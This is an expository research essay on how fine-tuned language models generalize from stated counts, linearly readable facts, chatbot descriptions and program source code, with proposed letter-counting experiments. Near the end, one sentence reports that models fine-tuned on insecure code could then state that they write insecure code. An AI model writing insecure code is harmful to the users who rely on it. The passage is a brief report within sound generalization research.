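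An experiment could separate the two kinds of variety by fine-tuning three copies of a model on the same number of examples. One copy would see a few hundred words with 24 wordings each, another thousands of words with one wording each, and the third an intermediate number of both. The researchers would then ask questions like those in the table about trained words, and plain counting questions about held-out words. If many wordings improved only the answers about trained words, the model would have learned to use stated counts without learning to count.

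## Which known facts support new learning

Fine-tuning on stated counts can generalize to held-out words if the model already knows something about their letters. But a model may be able to recall a fact without being able to generalize from it in a given task. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call such a fact inert. They call a fact active if it supports generalization beyond its own recall.

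Generalization here means inferring what is probably true, even when it can't be proved. Suppose a text describes a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, but doesn't state her native language. A model should assign a high probability to French, because most people with that background are native French speakers.

### Paris, Munich and the crab

A model has already learned that Paris and Munich are in Europe and that Tokyo is in Asia. Mehri and Schütze assign each continent an animal at random, such as the crab for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They then fine-tune the model on the animals for some of the places. In the training text, the animals are emblems in an invented novel ("The emblem of Italy shows the crab"), and continents are never mentioned. Once the model has learned that Paris goes with the crab, they ask it for Munich's animal, which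 they left out of training.

Memorizing one animal for each place would fit the training text but would not help with Munich. To answer "crab", the model must have linked the animal to something Paris and Munich have in common. It cannot have read the answer anywhere, because the researchers chose the animals at random.

They repeated the test on eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using 70 relations, such as a company and its headquarters city, or a town and its population range. Each model saw every training fact 80 times, in four wordings, and learned all of its training labels perfectly, so its failures on held-out subjects do not come from too little training.

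### Three measures

For each model and relation, Mehri and Schütze measured three things:

- Recall is how often the model, before fine-tuning, gives the original answer, for example by continuing "Paris is located in" with "Europe".
- Linear readability, which they call Pre-linearity, is how well a linear probe reads the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's name, also before fine-tuning.
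- Generalization is how often the fine-tuned model gives the right new label for held-out subjects.

In all three, the only candidates are the relation's own answers or labels, and each has equal weight regardless of how many subjects it has. So with five continents, a model that always answers "Europe" scores 20%.

Some relations have only a few dozen training subjects, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers. An ordinary linear probe could fit almost any grouping of so few subjects. Mehri and Schütze therefore first reduce each hidden state h to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states differ most:

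zₖ = vₖ · (h − μ) / σₖ, for k = 1 to 16.

Here μ is the average state, vₖ is the k-th direction, and σₖ is the spread of the states along it. Dividing by the spread puts all 16 numbers on the same scale. The probe's prediction is

softmax(Wz + b),

where Wz + b gives one score for each answer, as in any linear probe, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers test the probe on subjects it was not trained on and subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer.

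### Readability predicts better than recall

The more readable a relation was before fine-tuning, the better its new labels generalized. Across the 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. With a correlation of 0.90, a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in generalization.

Other properties could raise both measures. For example, a relation with few answers is easier for both the probe and the fine-tuned model. Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects' names occur in a large collection of web text. With all four controls, the correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82. In one model, they also replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, and the correlation hardly changed.

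Recall alone had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74 with generalization. This fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for readability, while the correlation for readability was still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for recall. Recall therefore helps predict generalization, but much less than readability does.

This comparison favours readability, because the probe learns from labelled examples while the model answers without any. A model that has learned the continents but is biased towards answering "Europe" would score badly on recall, for the same reason that some models answer "1" to every letter count. Measuring recall with a few worked examples in the prompt would be fairer.

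The probe and the fine-tuned model also have almost the same task. Both learn from the same subjects, sorted into the same groups, and the probe works the same way whether the groups are called Europe and Asia or crab and zebra. Readability therefore measures how well a very simple learner extends the groups to new subjects, and some relations will be easier for any learner. This makes a high correlation less surprising, but not inevitable. The model could have computed Munich's continent as it does when asked for it, and then linked the animal to the continent, in which case recall would have been the better predictor.

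### What the wrong labels reveal

Each wrong label can be translated back into an original answer. If the model gives Munich the zebra label, which stands for Asia, it has treated Munich like the places in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 such errors and compared them with two rankings of the original answers, one from the probe and one from the model before fine-tuning. If Asia was the probe's second choice for Munich but was not in the model's top three before fine-tuning, the error counts towards the probe. An error that fits several explanations counts partly towards each.

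The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, and the model's own top three received 11.5%. Some matches occur by chance, so the researchers shuffled each model's wrong labels among its errors. The shares then fell to 8.8% and 7.3%. The probe's answers were therefore 12.7 points above chance, and the model's own were 4.2 points above it.

This is better evidence than the correlation for the claim that fine-tuning draws on what the probe reads, because it concerns individual subjects. A relation that is easy for every learner would produce high scores on both measures, but it would not make the model and the probe place Munich on the same wrong continent. Still, the two rankings together account for only a third of the result. The rest is either due to other factors, such as a preference for the most frequent label, or unexplained.

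### How facts become readable

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li had already connected linear readability with later use. They trained the models that compared people's birth months on five varied biographies of each person. Part 3.1 of the same series explains why this variety matters.

For comparison, they trained a model on only one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. It learned the biographies almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as where each was born, and asked the same questions about the other half. It answered 9.7% correctly, while the model trained on the five varied biographies of each person answered 96.6% correctly.

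Probes showed where the models had stored the facts. After training on one biography per person, probes could identify a person's employer with only about 2% accuracy until just before the text named the employer, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to the whole preceding passage, including the birth date, university and subject of study. A question that gives only the person's name doesn't include that passage. After training on varied biographies, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the biography stated any of them.

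Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the models only a person's name and probed for the facts. The probes' accuracy closely matched that of the fine-tuned models' answers. The probes were linear except for a small adjustment to the token embeddings. So in these experiments, fine-tuning could extract a fact only to the extent that the model had stored it on the person's name in a nearly linear form.

Not every fact needed its own varied text. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, to the training data, with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with single biographies rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

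Another remedy was to mix the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Even with only one biography per person, the model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of mixed training to its making a person's hidden state in a question similar to the one in the biography, which lets the model retrieve the stored fact.

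Real facts that a model knows also vary in how easily they can be read from its hidden states. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested 47 relations in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, keeping only examples that the model answered correctly. They replaced the model's computation from the subject's hidden state s to the answer with a single linear step, Ws + b. In 48% of the relations, this gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. It often failed for other relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive.

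Frequency explains some of this variation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and their answers occurred together in training text. In the model OLMo-7B, a good linear step nearly always existed for relations whose pairs had occurred together at least 1,000 times on average. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000. The quality of the linear step had a correlation of 0.82 with these joint counts and 0.66 with counts of the subject alone.

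Mehri and Schütze controlled only for how often the subject occurs, so frequent pairings of subject and answer could still cause both readability and generalization.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that readability depends largely on what a model associates with a subject before any question is asked. They estimated these associations with the neutral prompt "X is known for", and the estimates correlated at 0.74 with the linear step's success across 28 relations. The linear step agreed with the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers.

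### Evidence from changing hidden states

Mehri and Schütze did not test whether changing how well a probe can read a relation affects generalization. Researchers could test this by taking an inert relation, training the model until a probe reads it well, and then repeating the animal test. Two other studies have intervened on hidden states, but to answer different, related questions.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on pairs of facts and asked questions that require both. For example, one fact might name a gene that is active in embryos and the other a drug that targets this gene, and the question asks for the drug without naming the gene. The smallest Qwen2.5 model recalled 99.8% of the single facts from a medical database but answered only 7.8% of the combined questions. When Dai and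 colleagues copied the hidden state at the first name from one layer into another, accuracy rose to 44.0%. The copying added no outside information, so the model must have held information it was not using. The 44.0% is an upper limit because they picked the layers that worked best.

This is causal evidence that a stored fact can be useless in one layer and useful in another. It does not show that linear readability causes the difference.

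*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a case where the subject's hidden state was not the obstacle to recall. Two copies of a small model were taught the same invented capitals, using only sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". One copy had earlier seen other capitals in five forms, including questions and commands, while the other had seen them only as statements. Both copies completed the trained sentences almost every time. Given the list entry "- Capital of X:", a format neither had seen, the first copy named the capital 97.7% of the time and the second never did.

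Replacing the second copy's hidden state just before the answer with the state from the trained sentence raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. The second copy had learned the capitals but not how to produce them in response to a list entry. Practice with a similar form raised accuracy on the list entry to 63.9% even when it paired countries with the wrong capitals.

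The model may therefore fail to use a fact in its answer if the question has an unfamiliar form, even when a probe can read that fact at the subject's name. Mehri and Schütze's test largely avoids this problem because the held-out question differs only slightly from the training sentences.

### What this would predict for letter counts

Two of the relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected are a word's first letter and its last letter. Mehri and Schütze dropped both, even though each met their size requirements, because the answer "can be read from the subject's own letters". A person can read the last letter of "orchard" from the word, but a language model has to learn it, just as it has to learn Munich's continent. The two relations would therefore have been a useful addition.

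Any prediction about letters is therefore an inference from other kinds of facts. Suppose words ending in y are labeled with a crab and words ending in d with a zebra. A model fine-tuned on many such words, including "strawberry" and "orchard", should label "cherry" with the crab, since probes can easily read a word's last letter from the model's activations at that word. Labels based on the number of different letters in a word should generalize poorly, because Acharya and colleagues could read that number from the activations at the word only 8 to 10 points better than guessing, after removing the influence of word length.

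The prediction is less clear for the number of r's. Datta and colleagues could read letter counts from the hidden states at the word, but their probes may have relied on shortcuts. Acharya and colleagues removed several shortcuts but did not probe for the count of a given letter at the word. A probe limited to the 16 largest directions could also miss letter information that a probe of the full state finds, because spelling probably accounts for little of the difference between words' hidden states.

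Training on "The word strawberry contains three r's" resembles the animal test, with "three" as the label and all words with three r's as the group. If the result carries over, fine-tuning should generalize to new words best for letters whose counts were most readable beforehand. Researchers could test this in an open model by measuring how readable the counts are for each common letter, fine-tuning a separate copy on each letter's counts, and comparing the copies on held-out words.

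But a model can calculate a letter count, unlike a continent. Before fine-tuning, a probe at the last token of "strawberry" may find only the two r's in "berry", and fine-tuning may then teach the model to add the one in "str". In that case, the model would generalize better than readability predicts. This may be how GPT-4o succeeded on new words after training on counts of r, or the counts may have been readable from the start.

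Testing a model on a word with more r's than any training word would help to show whether it has learned to count or only to sort words into groups. A model that has only learned to sort words into groups with one, two or three r's has no group for "refrigerator", which has four, but a model that has learned to count should answer "four".

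## Training on a description of a procedure

The fact that "strawberry" has three r's implies nothing about the number in "orchard". A method such as "Go through the letters and add one for each r" contains no answers, but anyone who can spell can use it to count the r's in any word.

A model trained only on the method cannot recite that "orchard" has two r's, because the training text contains neither the word nor the number. If it answers correctly, it must be following the method or using a way of counting it already had. The method also requires the model to know how the word is spelled, which the instruction does not teach.

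*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three forms in which a model may hold a rule: a formula, a description in words, and instances. For letter counting, these would be the sum Σᵢ [ℓᵢ = q], the instruction to go through the letters, and the three r's in "strawberry". Changing a rule in a model means changing all three consistently, whereas changing an ordinary fact means changing one association. Training a model on a method tests whether it can get from the formula or the description to the instances by itself.

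### Chatbots known only from descriptions

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned models on descriptions of them. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompt named Pangolin and asked a question in English, such as what the weather was like, and the model passed if it replied in German. It had to answer without writing out any steps first. Other chatbots had to give the opposite of an adjective or a country's international calling code.

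After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the grading. With 300 different wordings of each description, accuracy rose to 17%. The researchers also added examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These examples helped only when the descriptions were reworded.

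The 17% is an average over seven tasks, and a model that did one task perfectly and always failed the other six would score 14%. One task was close to recitation, because the chatbot had to reply to everything with the same sentence, which the description contained. As Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-3's earlier training had already taught it to do tasks such as replying in German. The description only had to indicate which ability to use.

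Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked in new ways, but they improved less at acting on them. Combining two descriptions was harder still, and the best model scored 9% when the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot.

A description can also affect what a model learns later. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin and rewarded it with up to one point for a positive review and ten points for writing in German. After 500 steps of this training, a copy that had been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time, while a copy trained without them never found the larger reward.

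### Writing a program and running it

Computer programs allow a stricter test. A program's source code specifies a method for every input, and researchers can compute the right output exactly. Language models also train on a lot of code and write it well.

However, a model that can write a program may still make mistakes carrying it out. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model gives a correct algorithm but makes mistakes following it, often when updating variables between steps. In *ReMind* (2025), every model tested wrote working code for a standard set of programming problems, but none was always right about how the code would run, and the weakest was right 55.3% of the time.

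The same gap appears with letters. The programming models that Xu and Ma tested could write correct counting programs, but they were no better at counting directly than the general models they were built from. A counting program describes the counting method, and the extra training text probably included many such programs. The models had evidently learned to write the method down without learning to apply it.

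*CodeReasoner* (2025) attributes such failures to training data that pair code with explanations but rarely show what happens as the code runs. Meta's *CWM* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model, was trained partly on records of more than 120 million Python functions running, with the values of the variables after each line. On the CruxEval test, it correctly predicts the outputs of short programs 94.3% of the time, but the test includes the code in the prompt, and running a program is harder when its code appeared only in training.

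### Two training errors and two orders

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, studied this harder case. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation that turns a training error into a correction for each weight. Suppose a program called f has the source code s, made up of the tokens s₁ … s_T. Training on the source code lowers the error

L_text(θ) = −Σₜ log P_θ(sₜ | request for f, s₁ … sₜ₋₁).

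If the program turns an input x into an output y, training on examples of its use lowers the error

L_run(θ) = −log P_θ(y | f, x).

L_text and L_run are both ordinary next-token errors. A model can bring L_text close to zero by memorizing the code, as it can memorize the sentence about strawberry, and L_run may not change. Cook and colleagues wanted to know when lowering L_text for a program also lowers L_run for that program, if the model isn't trained on any examples of the program's outputs.

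They divided their programs into two groups. For the practised programs, the training data contained the source code and examples of inputs with their outputs. For the text-only programs, it contained only the source code. They then tested the model on the outputs of the text-only programs, after training in one of two orders:

| Order | Trained first | Trained second |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Code and examples of the practised programs | Code of the text-only programs |
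| Retroactive | Code of all programs | Examples of the practised programs |

In the proactive order, the model already has practice connecting code to outputs when it learns a new program, but in the retroactive order it has to apply that practice to code it learned earlier.

In the main experiment, each group had 100 randomly generated programs that combined arithmetic with loops and conditions. Each practised program had 90 training examples, for a total of 9,000. The code of each text-only program appeared unchanged 30 times, with different requests and introductory sentences around it.

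### One function from its source code to an answer

One of the invented functions is called Blaankle. Suppose that it is in the text-only group and that the test asks for its output when x is −7:

| Line of code | Result |
|---|---|
| `t0 = x + x` | −14 |
| `t1 = 1 * abs(t0)` | 14 |
| `return t1` | 14 |

Blaankle doubles a number and removes any minus sign. Before the test, the model practises running other functions and learns to write out Blaankle's code on request. None of its training text gives an output for Blaankle, such as 14 for −7.

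The choice of input matters here, as the choice of test word does in letter counting. A model that had learned only the doubling would answer correctly for 7 but would wrongly answer −14 for −7. The inputs ran from −50 to 49, so the negative half can expose this mistake.

With written steps, the model can first recite the code and then work through it line by line. Once the code is in the text, the task is the same as running a program from the prompt. Without written steps, the model has to retrieve both operations from its weights and apply them to −7 in a single pass through its layers. A correct answer shows an ability in both cases, but only a direct answer shows that the model can use the stored program without writing it out first.

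### How well it works

Cook and colleagues found that models could run the text-only programs to a limited extent. The main tests used Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

In the proactive order, larger models did better, and all models did worse on programs with more operations. The smallest model could hardly answer without written steps. For the two larger models, written steps raised accuracy and made it fall more slowly as programs grew longer. Training on more programs also helped, but the 1-billion-parameter model needed 800 programs to match the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100.

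Cook and colleagues also added functions that apply one trained function to the result of another. The Llama models could not run these directly and only sometimes succeeded when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o sometimes gave the right output directly, but Cook and colleagues cannot rule out that OpenAI's service did extra, hidden computation. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had similar difficulty comparing two people.

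In the retroactive order, the type of practice mattered a great deal. The smallest Llama did better after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for right ones, than the largest Llama did after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training on a fixed set of right and wrong answers gave results in between. Cook and colleagues suggest that models benefit from learning from their own attempts, including the wrong ones. However, they trained each version only once, and their error margins cover only variation among repeated answers from the same model, so some of the smaller differences might not appear in a second training run.

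The revised *Programming by Backprop* is subtitled "An Instruction is Worth 100 Examples When Finetuning LLMs", which implies that training on a program's instructions can work as well as training on 100 examples of its outputs. But "an instruction" can involve many training texts, since the first version used 30 copies of each program's code. The approach also depends on practice examples, and the first version used 9,000. If each program takes 100 examples to teach directly, those 9,000 could have taught 90 programs. Instructions would therefore save examples only for someone who wanted to teach more than 90 programs, or who could reuse a model that had already had the practice.

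### Code, prose and prompts

Cook and colleagues also replaced the code with English descriptions. They described Blaankle as doubling a value and then returning the absolute value of the result. This description contains the same information as the code, but Llama-3.1-8B did much worse after training on such descriptions than after training on the code.

One possible reason is that the fixed structure of code makes a procedure easier to learn. Another, which Cook and colleagues also raise, is that developers had already trained the model heavily on code. The descriptions may also be harder to follow because they leave out the intermediate results, which the code names t0 and t1. Training on descriptions that name every intermediate result would test this. A short program might also teach letter counting better than a prose description such as "Go through the letters and add one for each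 r."

Varied wording was essential here too, as it was for the chatbots and for O'Neill's invented facts. But Cook and colleagues could leave the code unchanged and vary only the sentences around it. This suggests that training on the program in different contexts mattered more than training on different versions of it.

Cook and colleagues note that, in problems like these, models generalise better from information in the prompt than from information that appeared only in training. But models do not always follow instructions in the prompt, even when they understand them. *ICLWorld* (2026) tested AI agents on a set of computer tasks, repeating each task under three different rules and giving the agents the rule each time. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, succeeded on 48.6%, 48.6% and 75.7% of the tasks under the three sets of rules, but on only 37.8% under all three. The agents usually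 identified the rule correctly but then failed to carry it out. Models may therefore sometimes fail to run programs stored in their weights for reasons unrelated to storage.

Developers can avoid the problem by turning instructions into examples before training. In *Compile by Training* (2026), larger models read a written specification and produce inputs with matching outputs, which are then used to train a small component added to another model. This may work well in practice, but the trained model learns from examples, and the larger models interpret the instructions.

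*From Execution to Capability* (2026) takes a similar approach to scientific problems. A stronger model wrote solutions guided by a procedure, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained on those solutions and then worked without the procedure. It solved three of 30 held-out problems (10%), compared with two (6.7%) after training on solutions written without a procedure and one (3.3%) with no such training. These differences could easily be due to chance.

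### Ciphers that work on letters

One of Cook and colleagues' experiments used programs that operate on letters. They invented three ciphers, called Alice, Bob and Kevin, by changing well-known ones. A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Alice also adds the letter's position in the text, so later letters move further. With a shift of 3, and positions counted from zero, Alice turns "berry" into "eiwxf":

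| Letter | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Places moved | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Result | e | i | w | x | f |

The cipher turns the two r's into different letters, so the model needs to know the order of the letters as well as how many there are, whereas counting doesn't require the order.

GPT-4o was trained first on ordinary programming problems from the website Leetcode, with code and examples, and then on the source code of the ciphers, without any encrypted text. Before training, it never encrypted a text correctly with these ciphers, since their names gave no information about how they worked. Afterwards it did so with what Cook and colleagues call reasonable accuracy. Training on one kind of program had therefore helped it run a very different kind.

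For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-4o on worked examples of encryption, most with shifts close to 13 because a shift of 13 is by far the most common in real text. The copy trained on examples reached a higher peak accuracy, but the copy trained on code was much more consistent across shifts, as one would expect from a model that follows a general procedure. The comparison is not an entirely fair test of training on examples, though, because examples with evenly spread shifts might also have produced consistent results.

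The cipher code contains no spellings of ordinary words, so GPT-4o must already have known the letters in the texts it encrypted. This fits its nearly perfect letter counting when it writes out the steps. The training taught it a new way to use letters it could already retrieve. Llama-3.1-8B could not encrypt accurately even after training on many examples, so Cook and colleagues left it out of this experiment. Giving Llama each text as separate letters would show whether it failed at spelling or at moving through the alphabet.

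### What the practice teaches

Cook and colleagues' explanation is that practice teaches a model a general way of turning code into behaviour, which it can then apply to new code. On this view, an instruction in the training text works only if the model has learned how such instructions relate to what it should do.

The results with Leetcode problems support this. Practice on some of the problems made Llama-3.1-8B much better at others before it had been fine-tuned on their code. Leetcode solutions are common on the web, so the model had probably learned the code in its original training and could now use it. Fine-tuning on the code then improved the model further. The effect of training order also supports this. When Cook and colleagues mixed all the data into a single stage, the model needed more copies of each text-only program to do as well, perhaps because the early copies came before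 it had learned how to use them.

But practice could help in a simpler way, by training the models to retrieve a program's code when a question mentions only its name. Llama models can often run a short program from the prompt, so they may already be able to turn code into outputs and lack only this retrieval step. Jang and colleagues found something similar with invented capitals, where practice on the same kind of question helped a model retrieve facts even when the practice answers were wrong.

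Researchers could tell these explanations apart by shuffling the example outputs among the practised programs, as with the shuffled letter counts. If the model still succeeded on the text-only programs, practice with the form of the question would have been enough.

The written steps could also show whether a model fails at recalling the right code or at running it. If a model recalled the code 60% of the time and ran it correctly in 60% of those cases, its accuracy would be about 36%. A model that recalled the code 90% of the time but ran it correctly in only 40% of those cases would have the same accuracy but need different training.

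In the chatbot experiment, GPT-3 reached 17% on reworded descriptions without any examples of chatbots at work, which seems to conflict with the claim that practice is necessary. However, the tasks were already familiar, and ordinary training text contains many descriptions alongside the behaviour they describe. Models can also get from examples of a behaviour to a description of it. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work in which models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could then state that they write insecure code. Larger models may therefore get some of the necessary practice from ordinary text. No independent group appears to have published a replication of Cook and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear how much more practice the leading models would need.

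### A test with letter counts

Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training on letter counting. An invented rule would make a better test than the ordinary counting method, which already appears in models' training text, as German did in GPT-3's. For example, the "vorn" of a word could be its number of r's plus its number of e's. The vorn of strawberry would then be four, and the vorn of orchard would be two.

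Researchers could first train a model on other invented rules about letters, using both code and examples. They would then train one copy on the code for vorn, a second on statements that each give the vorn of one of 100 words, and a third on code that counts o's instead of e's. If the copies trained on code follow their rules, the first should answer two for "orchard" and the third should answer three.

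The copy trained on cases might also do well on new words by adding up a stored number for each token, but it would have no number for a token that appeared in none of the 100 words. The copy trained on the code for vorn should handle a word containing such a token as well as any other word, if it can spell it.
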